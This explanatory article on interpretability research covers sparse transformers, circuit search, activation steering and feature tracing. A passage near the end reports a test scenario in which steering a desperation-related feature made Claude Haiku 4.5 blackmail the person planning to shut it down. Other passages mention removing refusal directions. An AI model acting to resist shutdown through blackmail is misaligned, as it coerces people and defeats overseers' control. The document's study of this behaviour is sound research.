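Some critics doubt that large models have a readable description at all. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make this case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They say researchers want an explanation that is highly detailed but short enough for a person to keep in mind. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what they do, Hendrycks and Hiscott reason, the model could probably have been far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

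A summary that left out the details would miss the rare cases that no simple rule gets right, and these are often the dangerous ones. A neuron's label can also fail on new text. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, in which researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron. On a different set of texts, the pattern vanished, and a different kind of sentence activated the neuron most. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without tracing single molecules.

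The argument about length rules out only a very short explanation, which Olah never expected. He wrote three years earlier that understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. Programmers work on an operating system without keeping all of it in mind. They look up the part they need, which is enough as long as the parts are fairly independent. A description of a model could therefore run to millions of lines and still be useful.

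The size of the file also doesn't determine how long a description has to be. The small network that learned modular addition has many thousands of weights, but a few lines of trigonometry describe its method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue more generally that a model can handle new data only by capturing regularities in its training data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. Models also memorise things. A million people's birthdays follow no rule, so a full description of a model's knowledge of them would be about as long as the list itself. But a programmer would keep such a list in a database and would only need to understand how the program looks things up.

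Nobody might understand a description even if it is short, just as a zip file is shorter than the document inside it but much harder to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise, a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. So far, the evidence for this conjecture comes mainly from small networks and selected behaviours.

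None of this answers the objection about rare cases. The account of the six neurons behind "an" fails on some stock phrases, which does no harm. But an explanation of how a model refuses dangerous requests could do harm even if it were wrong for only one request in a thousand. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore have a good argument against relying on a summary for safety, but a weaker one against explaining particular behaviours in detail.

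### Training a model to be readable

Researchers at OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by training models that are less tangled from the start. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections.

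The models were similar to GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After every update, the training program kept only the weights that were largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if it kept two of a neuron's weights 0.9, −0.02, 0.4 and −1.1, they would be 0.9 and −1.1. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. The program started with a dense model and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. It also limited the activations so that about one in four was nonzero where parts of the model read and write.

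Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, a second program searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it with every other part of the model fixed at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

One of the tasks was to close a string with the right kind of quote. The circuit that the team found works as follows:

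1. In the first layer, one MLP neuron is positive on any opening quote, single or double. The researchers call it the quote detector.
2. A second neuron in the same layer is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one, so it represents the type of quote.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the quote type as its value. At the end of the string, it therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
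4. The copied value raises the logit of the matching quote.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head's attention score is 10 for the opening quote and 0 for each of five other tokens. The opening quote then gets exp(10) / (exp(10) + 5) of the attention, or 99.98%, so the head copies the quote's type almost perfectly.

The circuit has 12 nodes, which are neurons or single entries of other vectors, and 9 connections. It corresponds closely to the two lines of code at the start of this section. The detector and the head together do what `find_last_quote` does, and the second neuron's value corresponds to `opening_quote`. The four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a reader could plausibly have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance. However, the researchers had to supply the names, and not every node keeps the same meaning throughout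 the training text.

### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

A second circuit let the team predict errors, much as a programmer finds a bug by reading code. The task is to close a Python list with one bracket if it is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and chooses two brackets if the average is above a threshold. With an invented threshold of 0.15, this method makes two kinds of mistake:

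| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues reported both mistakes. The full sparse model failed on long nested lists, as the isolated circuit did, and so did dense models of similar ability. These failures are better evidence that the explanation is right than a high faithfulness score, because the explanation predicted them on inputs the team had not used to find the circuit.

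This circuit was harder to read, though. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and smaller parts that the summary leaves out have another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. They could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen them because they looked simple.

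### What readability costs

On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable systems. They hope to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and to look for the same circuits in larger dense models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts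 of even the small models remain unexplained.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to edit a dense one. They trained the two together, along with small maps called bridges that translate between their activations. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type to "single" and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

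### Small circuits that mislead

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the circuits looked readable. On the third task, the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse models didn't have it.

Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the models were doing. One task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. Two rules give the right answer whenever the two people have different genders:

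- choose the pronoun that fits the first name, or
- choose the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name.

If both people are men, only the first rule works. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when the genders matched, so it can't have been using the second rule. Drori ran the circuit search 100 times, using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, and 77 runs found a circuit that did the task well. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched. They used the second rule, so reading them would have given the wrong explanation of how the full model chose pronouns.

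The search even found a circuit for the nonsensical task of writing "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The circuit achieved over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. In other cases, a node had one meaning in the circuit and another in the full model. By selecting what to switch off, the search can evidently assemble a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

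Drori set the unused parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori concedes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have needed around 100 nodes just to choose a pronoun. The criticism applies to the search for circuits, not to sparse training. It is also weaker for the bracket circuit, because the full model made the mistakes that the circuit had been used to predict. One reply to the post suggests a stricter search, in which an opponent tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which unused parts to switch off.

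### Reading single weights

If the search for circuits can mislead, researchers could try to interpret the weights without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one nonzero weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They scored each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies:

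recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0001, the rule recovers 0.9 of the increase. A rule that applied almost everywhere would also score well, so the researchers rejected rules that covered more than half of the text. They also required that restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply recover at most 0.25 of the increase.

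| Model | Weights that pass on one new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

One weight in OpenAI's model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". Another group of weights feeds a neuron that responds to numbers, and some of those weights respond separately to one-, two- or three-digit numbers. The sparse models are clearly more readable than the dense ones, but at least 85% of their nonzero weights still have no reliable description, and even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Some of the undescribed weights may follow rules that the test can't express, since it is mostly limited to a few neighbouring tokens.

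### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Two later papers avoid most of the drawbacks of sparse weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) keeps the weights dense and limits how many neurons can be active. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 MLP neurons per layer, and at most 8 of them are active for each token. Given a description of a neuron, a language model picked out the passages that activate it with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The team also estimated that a layer needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when the number of active neurons is cut from 64 to 8.

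For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the model's probability for "eat". Some respond to words in the prompt, some respond to Jack's hunger, and some promote the word "eat". But the team found these neurons by setting all the others to zero, so the circuit might have the faults that Drori describes.

Like the microprocessor, this model is useful for checking other methods. Its neurons are mostly readable already, so the team compared them with the features that a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder found in one of its layers. The output vectors of the transcoder's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest real neuron, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder's. Transcoders do better, but they recover the neurons only roughly, even though this model suits transcoders unusually well.

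Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an ordinary finished model. They approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few entries and writes to a few others. Fitting the matrices took less than 1% of the text that the team used to train a transcoder of similar accuracy, and the resulting circuits typically needed fewer connections. The method worked on single matrices of models as large as Qwen3.5-27B and, after some further training, on all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once. However, these comparisons count connections, and people may still be unable to tell what a unit with few connections does.

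## Steering a model by changing its activations

Activation steering requires only a direction in the model's activations that is associated with some behaviour, such as a cheerful tone, not an explanation of how the whole model works.

### Finding a direction and adding it

The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract two averages. A researcher runs the model on prompts that contain a concept and on prompts that don't, and saves the activations at one layer. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, where H₁ holds the activations from prompts with the concept and H₀ those from prompts without it:

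v = (1/|H₁|) Σ_{h ∈ H₁} h − (1/|H₀|) Σ_{h ∈ H₀} h

Whatever the two sets have in common should mostly cancel out, so they need to match in everything except the concept. If all the cheerful prompts happened to be about holidays, v would also push the model towards holidays. While the model writes, a program replaces the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

The researcher chooses the steering strength α. A negative value pushes the model away from the concept.

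Suppose activations have only two entries, and two cheerful texts give (3, 2) and (5, 4), which average to (4, 3). Two neutral texts give (1, 1) and (3, 3), which average to (2, 2). Subtracting the neutral average from the cheerful one gives the steering vector v, which is (2, 1).

The model now has to continue "The film was", and its activation is (1, 3). For simplicity, assume that the unembedding is applied directly to this layer. The unembedding vectors are (−1, 2) for "dull", (1, 1) for "wonderful" and (3, −1) for "joy". Each word's logit is the dot product of its vector with the activation.

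| α | Activation | Logits of dull, wonderful, joy | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 3) | 5, 4, 0 | 73%, 27%, 0.5% |
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5, 7, 5 | 11%, 79%, 11% |
| 4 | (9, 7) | 5, 16, 20 | 0%, 2%, 98% |

A moderate push gives "The film was wonderful", but a strong one gives "The film was joy".

### Why too strong a push ruins the text

If u is a word's unembedding vector, its logit after steering is

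u · h′ = u · h + α(u · v)

The first term depends on the text so far, while the second is the same at every position: 5α for "joy", 3α for "wonderful" and 0 for "dull". With α = 4, steering alone puts "joy" 8 logits ahead of "wonderful" and 20 ahead of "dull", whatever came before. The first term can rarely offset such a difference, so the model writes "joy" again and again.

In a real model, more layers follow the one that researchers steer. Each part of those layers first rescales the vector to a standard length, so the larger αv is, the less the original activation contributes.

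In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues steered four language models towards ten simple topics on 210 open-ended prompts. When one method steered Gemma-2-2B towards yoga at a suitable strength, the model continued a sentence about an upcoming holiday with yoga retreats in Costa Rica. At the highest strength, the same method produced little except the word "Yoga". A mean-difference vector for yoga, also at the highest strength, made the model repeat the unrelated word "initially".

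The useful range of steering strengths can be narrow. When dlouapre investigated why some attempts at steering work much better than others, the best strength was about half the size of a layer's typical activation. In the example above, that would be an α of about 0.7, which is enough to make "wonderful" the most likely word.

### Other ways to choose the vector

Researchers can also get a vector by training a probe to recognise the concept and using the probe's weights. They can instead use the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature, which requires no labelled examples of the concept, but someone has to pick the right feature. Or they can learn the vector directly, by adjusting v until the steered model gives more probability to the desired answers.

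A direction that is good for recognising a concept may be poor for steering. Bhalla and colleagues' probes recognised all ten topics with 100% accuracy, but steering with them required large changes to the activations before the topic appeared in the output. The team thinks the probes had learned incidental differences between the example texts. Autoencoder features, by contrast, often had the wrong labels. One feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes responded to beans instead, and turning it up only sometimes made the model mention coffee.

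For these simple topics, the most successful directions mostly came from the model's unembedding matrix. But this method is limited to what a few words can express, and the team couldn't use it to make a model answer in French. Asking for the topic in a prompt gave a better combination of success and coherence than any method that changed activations.

Researchers can also vary where and when they steer. A method called inference-time intervention changes only the attention heads whose outputs best separate the two kinds of example. Other methods apply the vector only under set conditions:

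h′ = h + α g(h) v

In a conditional method called CAST, which Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *RealControlBench*, g switches the vector on only when the activations match a chosen kind of request. The model can then refuse those requests and answer others normally. In the method that Heyman and Vandeputte trained to imitate prompts, the strength varies from token to token, with

g(h) = ReLU(w · h + b)

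Training determines w and b, so the information about where to steer comes from the model. In the example above, such a function could steer strongly where the sentence needs an adjective and weakly elsewhere.

### Anthropic's test on social bias

In 2024, Anthropic showed that turning up an autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. The company then tested whether the technique could do something more useful in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). The researchers adjusted 29 features related to social bias and political views, and tested the model on multiple-choice questions about bias, political opinions, and general and medical knowledge.

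The steering factors ranged from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on the knowledge questions held up fairly well for all 29 features. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and some settings made the model unusable.

Within the safe range, steering with a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3%. It lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. Accuracy on the bias questions stayed about the same.

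Other features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Turning up "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature for immigration changed those answers by only 3.9%.

Anthropic explains that a feature's label describes the texts that activate it, and that the feature does not necessarily have a matching effect on the output. The test covered a tiny share of the model's millions of features and used multiple-choice questions, whose answers can differ from what a model writes freely. In a small extra experiment, prompting the model had about as many side effects as changing its features.

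Researchers have to test a steered model for side effects, and Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of check. If developers steer a model to stop refusing harmless requests, they should test whether it can still write fluently and do unrelated tasks, whether it still refuses harmful requests, and whether those refusals hold up on unfamiliar inputs. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, so developers need to repeat their safety tests on the steered model.

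An average score can hide such problems. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests steering meant to suppress stereotyped outputs in models before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the steering worked as intended. Afterwards, it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which the overall score didn't reveal.

### Vectors for character traits

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their program needs only a description of the trait. From this, a language model writes five instructions that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and 20 questions. The program collects ten answers to each question under each instruction, which gives 1,000 answers with encouraging instructions and 1,000 with discouraging ones. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations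 for these two sets of answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists several uses for a vector that represents a trait. Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Developers can also use the vector to monitor the trait without changing the model.

Heyman and Vandeputte later compared persona vectors with prompts on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Since stronger steering makes text less coherent, they adjusted α until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. They then scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, out of 100:

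| Model | Mean difference, one layer | Vectors trained to imitate a prompt, all layers | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

The mean-difference vectors worked, but at this level of coherence they were far weaker than prompts. When the researchers fixed coherence at 80 out of 100 instead, the scores rose to 46.1, 49.8 and 74.8.

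Heyman and Vandeputte trained the vectors in the middle column to reproduce the model's activations when the instruction is in its prompt, using answers where prompting had succeeded. Varying the strength from token to token helped a lot when they steered only one layer. When they steered every layer, constant-strength vectors trained in the same way did almost as well, scoring 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6. Much of the improvement in the table therefore seems to come from training the vectors and using every layer. The method needs a prompt that already works at least some of the time.

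### Concept vectors from a nonlinear classifier

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of a study that *Science* published in 2026, found vectors for a much wider range of concepts. These include human and programming languages, Shakespearean English and the rating in a product review. The method can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept and has four steps, which the researchers carry out separately for each layer:

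1. Train a nonlinear classifier f to tell from an activation x whether the prompt contains the concept.
2. For each example, compute the gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the classifier's score fastest.
3. Combine the gradients into a matrix, M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ, and retrain the classifier so that the directions that matter most in M count for more. Repeat this several times.
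4. Take the top eigenvector of M, which is the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive overall.

Suppose there are two examples, with gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). The diagonal entries of M are 9 and 1 and the others are 0, so the top eigenvector is (1, 0). The classifier depends mostly on the first entry of its input, and (1, 0) is the direction to steer along.

The team steers the model by adding each layer's vector at every token position. They can also combine concepts by adding their vectors together, for example to get dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. Some earlier attempts to combine vectors had failed.

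The team also used the vectors to detect concepts. On one set of test questions, a detector built on Llama-3.1-8B recognised made-up answers with 93.8% accuracy. GPT-4o reached 65.2% when the team asked it to judge the same answers. But logistic regression on the same activations reached 93.5%, so most of the advantage came from using the model's activations rather than from the nonlinear classifier.

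Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". That would be an advantage over prompting, but it doesn't show how reliably steering works. According to UC San Diego, the team next wants to adapt the steering to specific inputs.

### AxBench and the comparison with prompts

*AxBench* (2025) made it possible to compare many methods on the same concepts. Two of its test sets each contain 500 concepts, taken from autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A judge model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept (c), how fluent it is (f) and how relevant it is to the question (r). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

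score = 3 / (1/c + 1/f + 1/r)

An answer that scores 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0.5 for relevance gets an overall score of 1, although its ordinary average is 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is also 0. A method therefore can't do well by mentioning the concept constantly and ignoring the question.

Heyman and Vandeputte report these scores, most of them from earlier studies:

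| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder feature | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Mean difference | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Learned vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Prompt | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Vectors trained to imitate a prompt, all layers | 0.87 | 1.12 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses few computing resources because it trains small additions to the weight matrices. Fine-tuning all the weights of the smaller model scored 0.71, close to the prompt's score.

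The autoencoder features did worst, even though the concepts came from autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison was partly unfair. When they used labelled examples to select and label the features, autoencoders came close to LoRA. This suggests that the directions were better than their labels. However, LoRA still scores below a prompt in the table.

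The vectors that imitate prompts beat the prompts because they make the model express the concept more strongly. On the smaller model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant. Activation steering can therefore match a prompt on this kind of task, but no method came close to the maximum score of 2.

### Broad styles and exact words

Whether steering works depends a great deal on how specific the request is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested the same aims at three levels of detail. For one personality trait, the levels were:

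- **what to express**: a preference for autonomy over dependence
- **how to express it**: by presenting decisions as the speaker's own choice
- **exact wording**: by including the term "self-authored"

They wrote eight concepts for each level in personality, sentiment and language style, 72 in all, with 70 training examples per concept. A judge model again scored concept, fluency and instruction following, this time from 0 to 4. These are the harmonic means for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three areas:

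| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Mean difference | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Learned vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |

Steering with a simple mean difference worked as well as a prompt when the aim was broad, but hardly better than no steering when the aim was exact wording. The learned vector did better, but its score fell to about 1 on the two other models. Increasing the steering strength, α, strengthened the concept up to a point, then made the answers less fluent and less faithful to the instruction. For exact wording, the concept score often stayed low even when the steering was strong enough to damage the text.

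Adding a constant vector makes the same words more likely at every position. This may explain why steering works better for tone than for a specific phrase. An enthusiastic tone can affect many words, but a phrase that should appear once needs a large increase in probability at one position and none afterwards.

Cai and colleagues found a similar gap in October 2026. They built vectors from 1,014 questions with and without an added instruction, then used them to steer models on 1,014 new questions that had no instruction. The instructions were to answer in lowercase, write a single sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, or end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!"

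On average, the best steering vectors produced the required form in 28.0–39.3% of answers, depending on the model, compared with 89.9–95.6% when the instruction was in the prompt. Steering worked better for writing in lowercase than for most other constraints, and no method that changed activations ended an answer with the exact sentence required. However, the comparison did not include the newer vectors that imitate prompts.

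Those vectors handle formatting better, but they also fail on some instructions. For example, a single vector for "write in sections" can't specify how many sections to write. Heyman and Vandeputte got their best results by combining vectors with prompts. On a set of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% with a prompt alone and 93.1% with a prompt and a vector, with almost no loss of coherence. For Phi-3-mini, the figure rose from 72.5% to 89.8%, while coherence fell from 84.6 to 82.2.

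### Reasoning and the use of tools

Cai and colleagues' benchmark, RealControlBench, also tests whether a steered model can still complete a task. They ran it on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

One test was to shorten the reasoning without making the answers worse. On Qwen3-8B, a prompt shortened the reasoning by 41.5% and lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 77.0%. None of the vectors shortened the reasoning by more than 3.2%, though they didn't lower accuracy much. On Llama, one vector shortened the reasoning by 22.8%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt shortened it by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%.

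Steering towards better mathematical reasoning had small and uneven effects. The team built vectors from 160 problems, using the difference between correct solutions by GPT-5.1 and the model's own attempts. On new problems from the same collection, the best vectors raised accuracy by 0.7–3.2 percentage points. On a harder competition, one of the vectors raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%, but the competition has only 30 problems, so that is five more correct answers. The same vector made no difference on another competition, and a vector built the same way for Llama halved its score on the harder competition.

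In tasks with tools, the model had to decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information, or explain that no suitable tool was available. Gemma-2-9B made the right decision 38.7% of the time without steering, at most 46.3% with steering, and 65.7% with a prompt. In longer conversations, where the model had to complete the whole task, the best steering vectors slightly outperformed prompts on all three models. On Qwen3-8B, for example, the success rate was 10.5% with a vector and 9.5% with a prompt, both too low for practical use.

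Vectors did somewhat better when the model had to judge whether a computer agent's action was safe. On Gemma, the best vector raised accuracy from 33.8% to 51.1%, compared with 48.9% for a prompt. But the model had only two labels to choose from, so random guessing would also be right about half the time.

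## Whether a better explanation gives better steering

An explanation of a model's behaviour is useful for steering if researchers learn something from it that they don't learn from comparing activations on two sets of prompts, such as which layer to edit or which of several similar features to turn down.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The editing method ROME changes the weights of a single MLP layer. Its developers chose the layer with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" in the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then restored the clean activation at each layer separately. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered much of the probability, so they concluded that these layers store the fact and edited it there.

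In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced facts in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and then edited each fact at several different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase and colleagues found almost no such relationship. Some layers were better places to edit than others, whatever the fact, and knowing a particular fact's tracing result hardly helped predict which edits would succeed. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. Tracing helped a little in one of them, where the edited model had to give the right answer despite the noise, which is close to what tracing measures.

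The tracing result can still be correct. Tracing shows where information about the fact passes through the model, while an edit only has to change the output, which it can do from many places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that layer 15 gives "Seattle" a lead of 4 logits over "Paris". Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at layer 6 that adds 6 logits for "Paris" puts "Paris" ahead by 2, as long as the later layers don't undo it. The original fact is still at layer 15, where tracing found it. Shone and Dunlap also found that models recall a fact along several paths, so the trace may have shown only one of them.

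Overriding the old answer may be enough to update a fact, but it isn't enough to remove dangerous knowledge, because the original can still be recovered. Where the edit is made should matter more for removal, and some evidence suggests it does. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which parts of a model to retrain. Some methods chose parts by their effect on the output, while another chose the MLP layers that look up the fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. When the researchers changed only the lookup layers, the edit held up better to questions in a different format, and the fact was harder for the models to relearn. An explanation of how the model recalls facts therefore improved the edit, although a score for how strongly each part affects the output had not.

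### A traced mechanism that led to a fix

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which tracing led directly to an intervention. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all of a set of 129 questions, each with two possible answers. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

The team traced this to attention. Features that detect harm interact with features related to refusal in the dot product between keys and queries, which lowers certain heads' attention to the correct answer. Suppressing just one of the refusal features raised accuracy to 93%.

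This supports the explanation, since the researchers designed the intervention to test the mechanism they had traced. It is weaker evidence that steering needs this kind of tracing. Other researchers had already stopped many models from refusing by removing a single direction from the activations, and they found that direction by subtracting averages. The same method might have restored the answers here without the tracing.

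### Two features for "green"

Choosing between features that look alike is harder. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) gives an example with the prompt "What is the color of grass?" Two features in the middle layers, A and B, are active on this prompt. Both respond to text about the colour green and directly promote words for green. Suppressing feature B changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing feature A does not change the answer.

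The researchers looked at which later features A and B each feed into. Feature A mostly connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web designers write as six characters. Feature B connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one for saying "green". The researchers therefore expected feature A to matter when the model was asked, "What is the hex value of green?" Suppressing feature A changed the model's answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

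To rank the connections, the team used a measure called TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution). It adjusts the weight w between a source feature s and a target feature t according to how active the two are together, where a is a feature's activity and E is an average over many texts:

TWERA(s→t) = w(s→t) × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Suppose two target features both have an average activity of 0.2. The source feature connects to the first target with a weight of 2, but the source and this target are rarely active together, and the average product of their activities is 0.01. The adjusted weight is 2 × 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.1. The source connects to the second target with a weight of only 0.5, but the average product of their activities is 0.4, so the adjusted weight is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1. The raw weights would rank these two connections in the wrong order for ordinary text.

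The team then collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike, but only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The score was

normalised rank = (rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and a random order scores 0.5 on average. The last column converts the scores into an average position in a group of five.

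| Information about each feature | Normalised rank | Position out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |

The usual descriptions of a feature were barely better than guessing for picking it out of a group of five. The groups were meant to be difficult, so the descriptions probably work better on ordinary features. Adding the downstream connections improved the right feature's ranking by less than half a place on average, and with only ten groups, the size of that improvement is uncertain. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

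The researchers also applied the method to features related to desperation. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. One candidate feature fed into features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for discussing it. Of these candidates, only the first made the model resort to blackmail when turned up. The connections had again identified the feature that would change the model's behaviour.

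### Choosing features by their effects

A simpler way to find out whether a feature steers the model is to try it. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov did this systematically for features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). They gave each feature an input score for how well it describes the text that activates it, and an output score for whether turning it up has the expected effect on the model's output. Few features scored high on both.

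Researchers who choose features by reading the texts that activate them are therefore likely to choose poor ones for steering. When Arad, Mueller and Belinkov discarded features with low output scores, steering with the rest worked two to three times as well and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. This fits the later finding that autoencoder features did much better on AxBench once researchers used labelled examples to select them.

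This is a much larger gain than the one from TWERA, but the output score comes from intervening on the feature and measuring the result, so it shows which features work but not why. Downstream connections could in principle predict a feature's effect before anyone intervenes on it, but so far they do this only slightly better than the usual descriptions.

### Searching for neurons that are enough

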